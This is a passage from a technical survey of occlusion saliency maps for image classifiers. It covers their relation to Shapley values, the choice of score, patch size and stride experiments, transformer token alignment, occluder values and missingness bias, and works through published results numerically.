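The sum runs over every set S of cues that does not contain i, |S| is the number of cues in S, and v is the score when only those cues are visible. The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An occlusion drop is the single term in which S contains every other cue, so that i comes last. That term has a weight of 1/d in the Shapley value, or 4% of the total weight when the image is cut into 25 squares.

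Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a "single-coalition Shapley estimate", where a coalition is a set of visible features. This is correct because the drop is one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. The two-cue classifier is a counterexample to their further claim that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside.

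Suppose that A and B occur independently, each in half of all images. This does not change how the classifier responds to a covered cue. With a fixed occluder value, the drop is always 0 for each redundant cue and always 1 for each jointly needed cue. The Shapley value is one half in both cases, so the drop always differs from it by one half, and averaging does not reduce this error. Sarpong and Commey calculate the Shapley values of two jointly needed features for the score x₁x₂, with both features equal to 1, and get one half for each. Setting either feature to 0 lowers that score by 1.

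Even if the patch is filled with random draws from other images instead of a fixed colour, the drop in score can differ from the Shapley value. Suppose the classifier scores 1 only when cues A and B are both present, and a random draw contains each cue half the time, independently. Replacing A lowers the average score from 1 to 1/2, so the drop is 1/2. Replacing both cues lowers the average to 1/4. Restoring A therefore adds 1/4 if A is restored before B and 1/2 if it is restored after, which gives a Shapley value of 3/8. If either cue alone is enough for a score of 1, the drop is 0 and the Shapley value is 1/8.

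Independence guarantees that two definitions of an absent feature agree, as Sarpong and Commey explain elsewhere in the survey. Drawing the feature's value without regard to the rest of the image gives the same average score as drawing a value that fits the rest. This removes one source of error in estimating a single contribution, but the Shapley value averages over many contributions. The drop in score is certain to equal the Shapley value if the patch has no interactions with the rest of the image. In general, averaging the patch's contribution over randomly drawn orders gives an unbiased estimate, but this takes many more forward passes.

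The drops show whether the classifier would still work with one cue hidden, which the Shapley values do not. The drop for each cue is 1 if the classifier needs both cues and 0 if either one is enough, but the Shapley value of each cue is one half in both cases.

### Logits and probabilities

The same forward passes give different maps depending on whether the score is a logit or a softmax probability. With two classes, the probability of a class depends only on d, its logit minus the other class's logit:

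probability = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

This curve is steep near d = 0 and almost flat far from it. Compare a patch that lowers d by 4 in two different images:

| d, intact | d, occluded | Probability, intact | Probability, occluded | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.99995 | 0.99753 | 0.002 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.762 |

The patch removes the same amount of evidence in both images, but the drop in probability is over 300 times larger in the second. Weak colours on a probability map may therefore mean only that the classifier was very confident to begin with, so comparing the strength of such maps across images is risky.

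The curve can also make cues appear to interact when their effects on the logits simply add. Suppose that d is 10 and that two cues each contribute 6 to it independently. Covering either one leaves d at 4, and the probability falls by only 0.018. Covering both leaves d at −2, and the probability falls by 0.881, so the cues look redundant on the probability map. When the classifier starts out less confident, independent cues can instead look jointly needed. If d is 2 and each cue contributes 4, covering either one lowers the probability by 0.762, but covering both lowers it by only 0.878.

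Comparing log-odds is one way to avoid the flat part of the curve. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), take the base-2 logarithm, and subtract the value after covering from the value before. With two classes, a fall of 4 in d gives 5.77 on this scale, whatever the starting point.

With more than two classes, maps of one class's logit and of its probability can also highlight different regions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if covering a region lowers every logit by 3, the logit map shows a drop of 3 there and the probability map shows no change.

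Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps made before and after the softmax for a photograph of an elephant, whose three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps, made before the softmax, show what supports each class by itself, and they looked alike because similar features support all three. The probability maps, made after the softmax, differed because they show what favours a class over its rivals, which in this photograph was the ears.

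When a question concerns two particular classes, the difference between their logits is a more direct score than either logit alone. Xplique can map changes in this difference because it accepts a user-supplied function that returns a single number for each image.

### Why a drop can be negative

In the linear formula, a drop is negative when the contributions w(x − b) under the patch sum to less than zero. This means the original pixels under the patch gave the class a lower score than the occluder value does.

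The sign of the drop can depend on the fill value b. For example, suppose a linear classifier gives weight 1 to a pixel with value 0.5. Covering the pixel with black (b = 0) gives a drop of 0.5, while covering it with white (b = 1) gives a drop of −0.5. The score rises in the second case because white adds more to the class score than the original gray did, even though the gray also counted in favour of the class. With a real network, the patch also creates an input unlike the training images, so the score may rise for reasons unrelated to what the patch covers.

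On a probability map, covering an object from a rival class can produce a negative drop even when the target class's logit stays the same. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and both classes have a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.5. If covering the cat lowers its logit to 1 and leaves the dog's unchanged, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.881 because the two probabilities must sum to one. The drop is then −0.381 in the dog's probability but zero in its logit.

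Zintgraf and colleagues give such an explanation for a photograph of a cockatoo that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly. The bird's face supported the prediction, but parts of its body counted against it. They think those parts were most likely evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf". A map for "white wolf", which can be made from the same forward passes, would test this explanation.

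Evidence against a class can also come from the object itself. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the same work, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) show a tabby cat whose ear strongly supported GoogLeNet's correct answer, while large parts of its face counted against that answer. They suggest the face looked more like another class of cat. The sign also depends on the classifier. In a photograph of a penguin, the head supported the predicted class in VGG but counted against it in AlexNet.

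Negative drops are easy to miss on a probability map of a confident prediction. A class with a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01, however strong the evidence against it that the patch covers, whereas a logit has no upper limit.

Patch size also affects the signs. Zintgraf and colleagues found the signs hard to interpret when they removed one pixel at a time, and they recommend larger patches for judging which parts of an image count for or against a class. But a larger patch is more likely to cover evidence both for and against the class, and then the drop shows only which was stronger.

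## Experiments on patch size and stride

Nobody knows beforehand which pixels a classifier relies on in an ordinary photograph, so if two patch sizes give different maps, the photograph alone is not enough to tell which map is more accurate. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) therefore made two artificial images, each containing a single object, for *SAM*, a study of how explanations change with their settings.

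### Two tennis balls

Bansal and colleagues made occlusion maps of two 224 × 224 pixel images, each showing a tennis ball on a black background, using patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. One ball was 19 pixels wide and the other 84. For the small ball, the marked region grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. For the large ball, the maps made with 5-, 17- and 29-pixel patches were blank.

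The growth follows from the earlier formulas for how far a small object spreads, in which w + p − 1 patch positions per axis touch the object and p − w + 1 hide it completely. The table applies these formulas to the small ball. The table's last column gives the largest share of the large ball that each patch can hide, treating that ball as a disc 84 pixels across.

| Patch size | Positions per axis that touch the small ball | Positions per axis that hide it completely | Largest share of the large ball hidden |
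|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 17 | 35 | 0 | 5% |
| 29 | 47 | 11 | 15% |
| 41 | 59 | 23 | 30% |
| 53 | 71 | 35 | 51% |

Once the patch is wider than the ball, each extra pixel of patch width adds, along each axis, one position where the patch touches the ball and one where it covers the ball completely. The marked region therefore grows whether the score falls at first contact or only when the ball is fully hidden. The region is square although the ball is round, because it marks the positions of a square patch.

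Redundancy explains the blank maps. A 29-pixel patch hides at most 15% of the large ball, and the classifier can evidently still recognise the ball from the rest. Someone who saw only a blank map might conclude that the classifier does not use the ball, although the image contains nothing else.

A patch sized for one ball works poorly for the other. A 19-pixel patch is just wide enough to hide the small ball, but it covers less than 7% of the large one. An 84-pixel patch can hide the large ball, but if that ball is in the middle of the image, every patch position touches it, so the whole map may light up. The same patch touches the small ball at 102 positions per axis, more than five times the ball's width. The right patch size depends on the size of the evidence, which the person making the map is often trying to find out.

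Both errors also occur in photographs. In a picture of a lit match, the region of positive evidence around the flame grew as the patch got larger. In a picture of a white fence, the probability hardly fell even with a 53-pixel patch, perhaps because the uncovered part of the fence looks much like the covered part. The fence is an extreme case, since Bansal and colleagues picked it as an example of maps that agreed especially badly across patch sizes.

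### A sweep over 1,735 photographs

To measure how much ordinary maps change, Bansal and colleagues drew 1,735 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation images that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained on images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead it. On the full validation set, the robust GoogLeNet is 51% accurate, against 69% for the standard one, and the robust ResNet-50 is 56% accurate, against 76%.

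For each photograph, they compared the map from a 29-pixel patch with the maps from patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels, always at stride 3. They used three measures of similarity. The first, Spearman's rank correlation, compares how two maps rank the pixels. The second correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in a map. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and gives identical images a score of 1.

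Similarity was low on all three measures. The appendix gives exact values for SSIM:

| Classifier | SSIM, 29 pixels against 5, 17, 41 and 53 | SSIM, 53 pixels against 52 and 54 |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.621 | 0.922 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.654 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.824 | 0.963 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.687 | 0.989 |

These values may understate the disagreement. SSIM contains small constants that push it towards 1 when both images are almost flat, and Bansal and colleagues did not rescale their occlusion maps before comparing them. Two almost flat maps therefore get a high SSIM even if their faint peaks are in different places. Some of ResNet-50's lead in SSIM could come from photographs in which occlusion barely lowered the probability at any patch size.

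Robust training did not clearly make the occlusion maps more stable. In the wide sweep, it raised the SSIM slightly for GoogLeNet and lowered it for ResNet-50. It had a large effect on SmoothGrad, which averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of an image. When the number of copies changed, the SSIM of the SmoothGrad maps was 0.785 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.978 for the robust one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust training makes these networks robust to small changes in individual pixels but not to a missing square.

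Averaged over the four classifiers, the SSIM was 0.70 for occlusion in the wide sweep, 0.84 for SmoothGrad, and 0.84 for Meaningful Perturbation when only its random starting point changed. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small blurred area that removes the class score. Bansal and colleagues describe occlusion's values as the lowest on average, but their appendix reports lower values for LIME, which covers random sets of irregular regions and averaged 0.63 when only its random seed changed. The ranking also depends on how much each setting changed, and widening the patch from 5 to 53 pixels increases its area more than a hundredfold.

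### A change of one pixel

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the patch size differed by a single pixel. The maps looked almost the same, with SSIM between 0.92 and 0.99, but their scores for locating the main object varied much more. Bansal and colleagues put this variation at about 10% of the mean for the two standard networks, but their appendix implies a larger share. The localisation error was 0.352 ± 0.093 for GoogLeNet and 0.465 ± 0.118 for ResNet-50, where the second number is the standard deviation across patch sizes for one photograph, averaged over the photographs. These deviations are about 0.1 in absolute terms, but about a quarter of the mean. For the robust networks, they were 12% and 18% of the mean.

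Both results can hold because SSIM averages over the whole map, while a localisation score can depend on a few pixels near a threshold. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use a typical procedure for heatmaps. They keep every pixel above 15% of the maximum and draw a box around the largest connected region. Suppose a map has two bright spots joined by a bridge at 16% of the maximum. If a slightly different patch lowers the bridge to 14%, the region splits and the box shrinks to one spot, even though no pixel has changed by more than 2% of the maximum.

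If each box is scored as either right or wrong, a photograph whose result differs at one of the three patch sizes has a standard deviation of 0.47. Averages of 0.093 and 0.118 would then mean that changing the patch size by one pixel changed the result for about 20% to 25% of the photographs. Bansal and colleagues point out that averages over the whole dataset can hide such changes, because some maps improve while others get worse.

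The accuracy scores also give no consistent best patch size. Insertion measures how fast the class score rises as pixels are added to a blank image in the order the map ranks them, and deletion measures how fast it falls as pixels are removed in that order. For GoogLeNet, patches around 53 pixels had a better average insertion score than the wide sweep of sizes (0.506 against 0.408, where higher is better) but a worse deletion score (0.162 against 0.146, where lower is better). The results for ResNet-50 conflict in the same way.

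### Choosing a size by eye

Selvaraju and colleagues made occlusion maps to compare with Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. They tried patches 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on one photograph of a cat and a dog, and mapped the score for "tiger cat". They preferred 35 pixels as a trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. On a 224 × 224 image, that patch covers 2.4% of the area and the 90-pixel patch covers 16%.

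This is a reasonable way to choose an illustration, but it only tests how the map looks. A viewer who prefers smooth, compact maps will tend to choose a patch size that produces them, whether or not that size suits the evidence in the image. The preferred size is also not much larger than the 29-pixel patch that failed to reveal the large tennis ball.

Two papers from other fields describe the same trade-off in their practical advice, though neither supports it with a sweep of patch or window sizes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of pathology methods, warns that large patches may remove several features at once, while small ones can amplify noise and give unstable estimates. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to brain recordings and justifies a window of 50 samples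 on the grounds that too large a window may blur local patterns, while too small a window may hardly disturb a feature that is spread over time.

The method in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) covers random combinations of cells in a grid. Grids of 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 cells were too coarse, and grids finer than 32 × 32 were too noisy, although more random masks could compensate for the noise. Repeating a sliding-patch run does not reduce its noise, because the patch positions are not random and the same image always gives the same map. That noise comes from the network's response to each small square.

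### What the stride changes

When the stride is larger than the patch, the gaps between patches can cover most of the image. With a 10-pixel patch and a 15-pixel stride, the patches cover (10/15)², or about 44%, of the area away from the border, and interpolation fills in the other 56%.

When the stride equals the patch size, the patches cover every pixel once, but the result depends on where the grid starts. For example, if one 16×16-pixel patch exactly covers an object, shifting the grid by 8 pixels in both directions means that four patches each hide a quarter of the object. If the classifier can recognise the object from any three quarters of it, its score would drop sharply with the first grid and not at all with the second.

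Overlapping patches reduce this dependence. The EEG study moved its 50-sample window 25 samples at a time. Herzog et al. (2025), in *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, covered parts of three-dimensional scans with an 18 × 18 × 4 box and moved it in steps of 10, 10 and 3 along the respective axes. Away from the border, each point of the scan therefore lies under about 4.3 boxes on average (18/10 × 18/10 × 4/3).

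Overlap also makes a map smoother, whatever the classifier does. With a patch of 29 pixels and a stride of 3, two neighbouring patches share 90% of their pixels, so their drops will usually be similar. The grid has 66 × 66 = 4,356 values, but only 49 patches of that size fit into the image without overlapping. A region of similar colour on the map is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of separate tests would be.

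A smaller stride adds some detail. If the score is linear, moving the patch s pixels to the right changes the drop in score by the contributions of the strip it newly covers minus those of the strip it uncovers. Each strip is s pixels wide, so a smaller stride locates a change more precisely. But the map records only the difference between the two strips, which are a patch's width apart.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a chest X-ray classifier that scores each square of the image separately. Averaging maps from shifted grids makes the blocks less visible, but requires more maps. With squares of width p and shifts of o pixels, it takes (p/o)² maps, which is one map when o = p and p² when o = 1.

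#### Enlarging the grid can move the evidence

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used a 29-pixel patch at stride 3 because moving it one pixel at a time was too slow. It then enlarged the resulting 66 × 66 grid to 224 × 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, so the finished map has 11.5 times as many values as the classifier produced. The paper notes that people often choose the patch size, stride and colour by rule of thumb, although changing them can alter the map radically.

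Bansal and colleagues describe the same enlargement, which has a side effect that grows with the patch. The centre of a patch can never reach the edge of the image. With a 53-pixel patch, the centres span only 171 of the 224 pixels, and stretching their grid over the full image magnifies the map by about

W/(n × s) = 224/(58 × 3) = 1.29,

where n is the number of positions per side. A peak that belongs 52 pixels from the middle of the image appears about 67 pixels from it. With a 5-pixel patch, the factor is only 1.01. The same evidence would therefore shift by about 14 pixels between the two maps, even if the classifier responded in the same place. Some of the disagreement in the sweep may come from this step instead of from the classifier.

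Selvaraju and colleagues avoided a size mismatch between the occlusion map and the image by padding the image with zeros. Another solution is to draw each value at the centre of its patch and leave the border blank.

### Alignment with the network's own grid

Convolutional networks reduce an image to a coarse grid. In GoogLeNet, the last convolutional grid has 7 × 7 cells, so neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart on an image 224 pixels wide. In VGG-16, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, 16 pixels apart. Two patches that cover similar content can therefore align differently with the cells and produce different drops in score. On a map, this could appear as a ripple with a period of 16 or 32 pixels. If the patch moves in steps of exactly that length, its alignment never changes, which hides the ripple, but the result still depends on the alignment. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Selvaraju and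 colleagues measured the size of this effect.

A vision transformer divides its input into an explicit grid of square tiles, called tokens, that all exchange information with one another. A common design, ViT-B/16, uses 196 tokens of 16 × 16 pixels. A 16-pixel patch hides exactly one token when aligned with the grid, but a quarter of each of four tokens when shifted 8 pixels along both axes. At a stride of 10 pixels, the patch aligns with the tokens at one position in eight along each axis, or one in 64 overall. A 15-pixel patch, the size in one of MathWorks' examples, is too small to hide a whole token. A patch must be at least 31 pixels wide to hide a whole token at every position.

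Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, measured how accurately networks classify ImageNet photographs with missing squares. They divided each photograph into a grid and blacked out some of the squares at random. With half of the 16-pixel squares black, the transformer DeiT-S was right 70% of the time and the similarly sized ResNet-50 only 0.1%.

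The transformers performed better when the width of the squares was a multiple of the token width, as with 32-pixel squares. This may not be entirely due to alignment, because large squares also leave larger pieces of the photograph intact when the same total share is hidden. In another test, Naseer and colleagues shifted the masks so that none matched a token. The overall pattern stayed similar, but the accuracy of ViT-L, a transformer with over 300 million parameters, fell significantly. They suggest that this may be because of its size or because its training images were varied less.

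These accuracies come from random masking, not occlusion maps, but they suggest that small patches will often give faint maps on a transformer. If a network can still classify an image with half of it masked, its output may hardly change when one token is occluded. The maps need not be blank, though, because the class probability can fall even when the predicted label stays the same.

The effect on accuracy also depends on which tokens are covered. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports a test that ranked the tokens of a ViT-B/16 by a score that was mostly high in the background. Covering more than half of the tokens, starting with the highest scores, did not harm accuracy, but covering 70% of them, starting with the lowest scores, cut it by up to 60%.

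Researchers with access to a transformer's internals can remove tokens instead of painting over them. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) stops the other tokens from taking information from the hidden ones. If the network reads its answer from a special class token, the result is the same as if the hidden tokens were absent. *LibraGrad* (2024) leaves the hidden tokens out of the input and keeps the position labels of the rest, partly because a network might use a blackened token as working space for other computations. Both methods remove only whole tokens, so no token is partly covered, but the map can be no finer than the token grid.

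That limit affects comparisons with an object's outline. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) notes that objects generally straddle the edges of tokens, and it counts a token as part of the object if more than half of its pixels are inside. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found similar coarse structure in gradient-based maps for ViT-B/16, with visible 16 × 16 blocks. Blocks of this size on an occlusion map could likewise come from the tokens rather than the photograph.

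As of October 2026, no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied patch size and stride for occlusion maps of a transformer. The closest result is in *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a separate network to produce heatmaps for two transformers and a recent convolutional network. Its scores stayed largely stable when the grid of covered regions changed during training. But this method differs from sliding-window occlusion, and maps for individual images may change even when average scores are stable.

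### Reporting a map at several sizes

A single patch size cannot suit objects of unknown size, so a map used as evidence needs maps made with other patch sizes alongside it. The following procedure is for an image 224 pixels wide.

1. Fix the class, the score, the occluder value and the rule for turning the grid into pixels before looking at any map.
2. Use patches of 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels, with strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32. A stride of a quarter of the patch size guarantees that some position hides any object up to three quarters as wide as the patch. It also keeps the overlap between neighbours equal at all sizes. In the sweep by Bansal and colleagues, the fixed stride of 3 meant an overlap of 40% at the smallest patch size and 94% at the largest.
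3. Draw each value at the centre of its patch, without stretching the grid, and show the uninterpolated grid beside any smoothed version.
4. Use one colour scale for all four maps and print the largest drop under each.
5. Repeat at least one map with the starting point shifted by a few pixels. For a transformer with 16-pixel tokens, compare patches that line up with the tokens against the same patches shifted by 8 pixels.
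6. Publish every map, including those that disagree, with all the settings and the software version.

The four maps take 3,572 forward passes in total, fewer than one map with a 29-pixel patch at stride 3. The doubling patch sizes would also have detected both tennis balls, because the 32-pixel patch completely hides the small ball at some position and the 128-pixel patch completely hides the large one. However, the 128-pixel patch cannot locate a ball of that size well.

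A region that stands out at several patch sizes is evidence that the classifier relies on something there. If the region appears only with large patches, the likely causes are a large object or redundant cues. Covering smaller parts separately and then together can test for redundancy. If the region appears only with small patches, the larger ones may be covering evidence for and against the class at once. A peak that moves when the grid shifts by a few pixels is not evidence for a precise location.

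Readers cannot make these distinctions when a paper reports only one preferred map without its settings. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that all explanation methods rely on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that papers state those assumptions alongside the heatmap.

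## Experiments on what to put in the patch

A convolutional network passes its filters over an unbroken grid, so every pixel under the patch needs a value. The drop in the class score therefore depends on the replacement as well as the original content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, list black, random colours, noise and blur among the common replacements and find no clear justification for treating any of them as the absence of content.

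### What each occluder value removes and adds

| Occluder value | What it removes | What it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gray | All colour and detail | A flat square with sharp edges | The evidence is gray, or the classifier reacts to flat squares |
| Black or white | All colour and detail | A flat square, often with stronger edges than gray | The evidence is itself dark or bright |
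| Dataset mean | All colour and detail | A flat square in the same colour for every image | As for gray; outside photography, the mean may be a value that real regions rarely have |
| Image mean | All colour and detail | A flat square whose colour changes from image to image | One object fills the image, so the mean is close to its colour |
| Random pixels | All colour and detail | Fine texture that photographs seldom contain | The classifier reacts to the texture; each new draw changes the map |
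| Blur | Edges and fine detail | A soft version of the original content | Colour or coarse shape is enough to recognise the object |
| Values sampled from the surroundings | What the neighbouring pixels do not predict | Texture that roughly fits the neighbours | The neighbours predict the evidence |
| Generated content | What the generator cannot reconstruct | New background or new objects | The generator redraws the object or invents another |

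For photographs, gray and the dataset mean are nearly the same choice. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which covers regions that contain particular concepts instead of sliding a patch, gives the ImageNet mean as red 124, green 116 and blue 104 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a slightly warm gray. It also uses both black and white occluders, with white included for concepts that are nearly black. Covering a pixel with its own value contributes nothing to the drop, but every pixel differs from at least one of black and white, so it can affect at least one of the two maps.

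If the score is linear, the average of the black-patch and white-patch maps also equals the mid-gray map. For pixel values x from 0 to 1 and weights w, the drop is the sum of wx for a black patch and the sum of w(x − 1) for a white patch. Their average is the sum of w(x − 0.5), which is the drop for a mid-gray patch. If the measured mid-gray map is very different from this average, the score does not change linearly with the colour of the patch.

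In a study of retinal scans, Lee and colleagues filled each patch with the mean of the pixels it covered. This keeps the patch's average colour and removes only the variation around it. A patch over clear blue sky would hardly change the image, so the classifier's score would barely drop even if it relied on the blue.

Blurring also leaves much of the image's information in place. The program in *Hide and Seek* blurs the whole image first and then copies the blurred pixels into the covered region, so the region mostly keeps its own average colour and picks up colours from just outside. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs with a radius of 10 pixels. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among 1,000 classes.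 Jain and colleagues could roughly tell by eye what their fully blurred photographs showed.

Agarwal and Nguyen also compared four replacements directly. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outline with each replacement, and ran another classifier, Inception-v3, on the results.

| Bird replaced with | Photographs still classified correctly |
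|---|---|
| Nothing (intact photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Gray | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that generated background removes the evidence more effectively than blur or gray. Their summary describes blurred and grayed-out objects as three times as recognisable as objects replaced with generated background. That is right for blur, but the ratio for gray is only 1.5.

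Noise lowered the accuracy most, although the bird's outline stays visible and the image looks nothing like a photograph. Low accuracy can mean that the replacement removed the evidence or that it confused the classifier, and this test does not separate the two. Filling the bird's shape with gray also preserves its outline. A sliding square does not trace the outline of what it hides, so gray may leave less evidence behind on an occlusion map than it did here.

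### When zero is black and when it is gray

Most image classifiers expect normalised pixel values. For each colour channel, the program subtracts the channel's mean over the training images and divides by its standard deviation:

normalised value = (original value − mean)/standard deviation

An occluder value of zero gives a black patch if the program inserts it before this step, and a patch in the mean colour if it inserts it afterwards. To get black after normalisation, the user has to enter −mean/standard deviation for each channel, the formula that *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses. With the usual ImageNet constants (means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225), the values are:

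| Colour of the patch | Red, green, blue before normalisation | Red, green, blue after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Dataset mean | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mid-gray | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.42 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

A patch value of 1 after normalisation is a light gray, with RGB values of about 0.71, 0.68 and 0.63, rather than white. Captum's default of 0 produces the mean colour if the user normalises the image before passing it to Captum, but black if normalisation is part of the model. Agarwal and Nguyen describe their occluder as both a zero image and a gray one, and both are correct because zero after normalisation is the ImageNet mean.

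Noise can cause a different error when the program stores pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A random value of −3 can wrap around to 253, which turns a nearly black pixel nearly white. The program in *Hide and Seek* clips its values to the valid range to prevent this. The simplest way to catch both errors is to take one occluded image just before it enters the network, reverse the normalisation, and view the result.

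Even a correctly placed zero can be an unusual value for the data. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that some bands of satellite images are rarely zero in normal use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses zero for maps of silicon wafers because it already marks the background there, although switching to blur changed how its networks ranked on deletion scores.

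### The classifier may react to the square

The main objection to flat patches is that they create off-distribution inputs. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has rarely, if ever, seen one with a gray square in it, so its response to the square may have little to do with what the square hides. Let x₀ be a photograph of the same scene in which the hidden content is really absent. The drop then splits into two parts:

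f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₀) − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the loss of evidence, and the second is the effect of the square itself. An occlusion map records only their sum. The second bracket can be positive or negative, so it can make an unimportant region look important or hide an important one.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested ordinary sliding patches most directly. On 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, they measured how much the classifier's probability changed while a 53-pixel patch was outside the box around the labelled object. The average change was 0.09 with a gray patch and 0.04 with a patch filled by a generative network. In a photograph of a nail, the probability began to fall while the gray patch was still far from the nail.

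Some of that 0.09 may reflect the classifier's use of the background. Backgrounds can support a class, and a generative network can restore a background that the gray patch removes, so the difference of 0.05 is not purely a reaction to the gray square. Still, with a gray patch of this size on this classifier, an average position outside the object produces a drop of about 0.1, so I would not base a conclusion on a drop of that size.

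#### Blanked squares and missing tokens

Jain and colleagues call these errors missingness bias, because the classifier bases its prediction on the pattern of missing regions instead of on what remains. They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They painted the squares black for the ResNet, while for the transformer they deleted the matching tokens and kept the position labels of the others.

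The ResNet changed its predictions quickly, even when the least important squares were blacked out first. With half of each photograph black, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues also measured how close the new predictions were to the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the ResNet's new predictions had little to do with the original content. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

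The bias was similar when the squares were filled with the dataset mean, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but did not remove it, and blur also leaves some of the evidence in place. The bias was smaller for very large squares, perhaps because a few large holes look less like a crossword than many small ones.

Deleting tokens explains only part of the difference between the networks. When Jain and colleagues painted the squares black for the transformer too, it still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as with deleted tokens. Their deletion method removes every token that the patch touches, so a 16 × 16 patch that straddles four tokens removes a 32 × 32 area, four times the area of the patch.

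When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet on images with half of the squares blacked out at random, its predictions were much more stable, while the same training hardly changed the transformer. A network can therefore learn to avoid the reaction to black squares. However, they point out that the retrained network is a different classifier, so an explanation of its behaviour may not apply to the original. Retraining is therefore a good option before a classifier is deployed, but of little use for explaining one already in service.

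These results apply more directly to methods that cover many regions at once than to sliding occlusion. A 29-pixel patch hides less than 2% of a 224-pixel image, far below the 25% at which the ResNet's predictions were no longer related to the photograph. The same limit applies to a result about LIME, which covers random sets of regions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours and found that the regions it ranked highest for the ResNet agreed across colours hardly more than random rankings would. The test was also severe, because the colours were black, white and fully saturated hues such as red and cyan. Agarwal and Nguyen found that 20.5% of their grayed-out LIME images were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

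One experiment by Jain and colleagues is closer to a sliding patch. They removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether each network still detected the other objects. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's predictions for those objects more often than deleting the corresponding tokens changed the transformer's. The people may have been real evidence for some objects, such as a skateboard, but both networks lost that evidence.

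### Averaging over plausible contents

Zintgraf and colleagues avoid committing to one replacement. Their method, prediction difference analysis, builds on work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko from 2008, and estimates what the classifier would predict if the content under the patch were unknown. It averages the prediction over the contents that could have been there:

p(class | rest of image) = Σ p(content | rest of image) × p(class | content, rest of image)

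The sum has a term for every possible content of the patch, far too many to list, so the program estimates it from a few samples. The simple version, marginal sampling, fills the patch with pixels from the same location in other photographs. This ignores the rest of the image, so it can put a square of grass in the sky, and averaging over several such images does not make any of them look natural.

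Conditional sampling fills the patch with contents that fit the neighbouring pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues used a patch of 10 × 10 pixels inside a window of 14 × 14.

1. Collect many 14 × 14 windows from photographs and calculate the mean of each pixel value and the covariance of each pair. The 2016 version by Zintgraf and colleagues used about 25,000 windows. These numbers define a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many values at once.
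2. Place the patch on the image and read the border around it, which is two pixels wide when the patch is in the centre of its window. In a colour image, the border has 96 pixels and 288 values, and the patch has 100 pixels and 300 values.
3. Work out the distribution of the 300 hidden values given the 288 visible ones.
4. Draw ten contents from this distribution, run the classifier on each resulting image, and average the ten probabilities.
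5. Convert the intact and the averaged probability to log-odds, subtract, and credit the difference to every pixel under the patch.
6. Repeat for every patch position and give each pixel the average over all the patches that covered it.

Step 3 has an exact formula. Let A stand for the hidden values and B for the visible ones, μ for their means and Σ for their covariances. The hidden values then have

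mean = μ_A + Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ (x_B − μ_B) and covariance = Σ_AA − Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ Σ_BA.

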